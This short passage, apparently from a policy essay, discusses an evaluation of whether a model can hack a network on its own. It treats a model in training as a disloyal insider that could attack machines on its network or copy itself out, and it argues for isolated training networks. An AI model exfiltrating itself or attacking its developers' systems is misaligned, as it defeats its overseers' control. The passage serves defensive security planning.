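The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The institute also did not test whether a model could cross an air gap.

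The head start is a weaker objection when the attacker is the model in training, because that model is already inside the network. Isolation would make it harder for the model to copy itself out, but would not stop it from attacking other computers on the same network. Thiergart and colleagues count disloyal models as insider threats, but their first draft contains no measures specifically against such models. Until such measures exist, a developer should train a frontier model on a dedicated network, separate even from other classified work.
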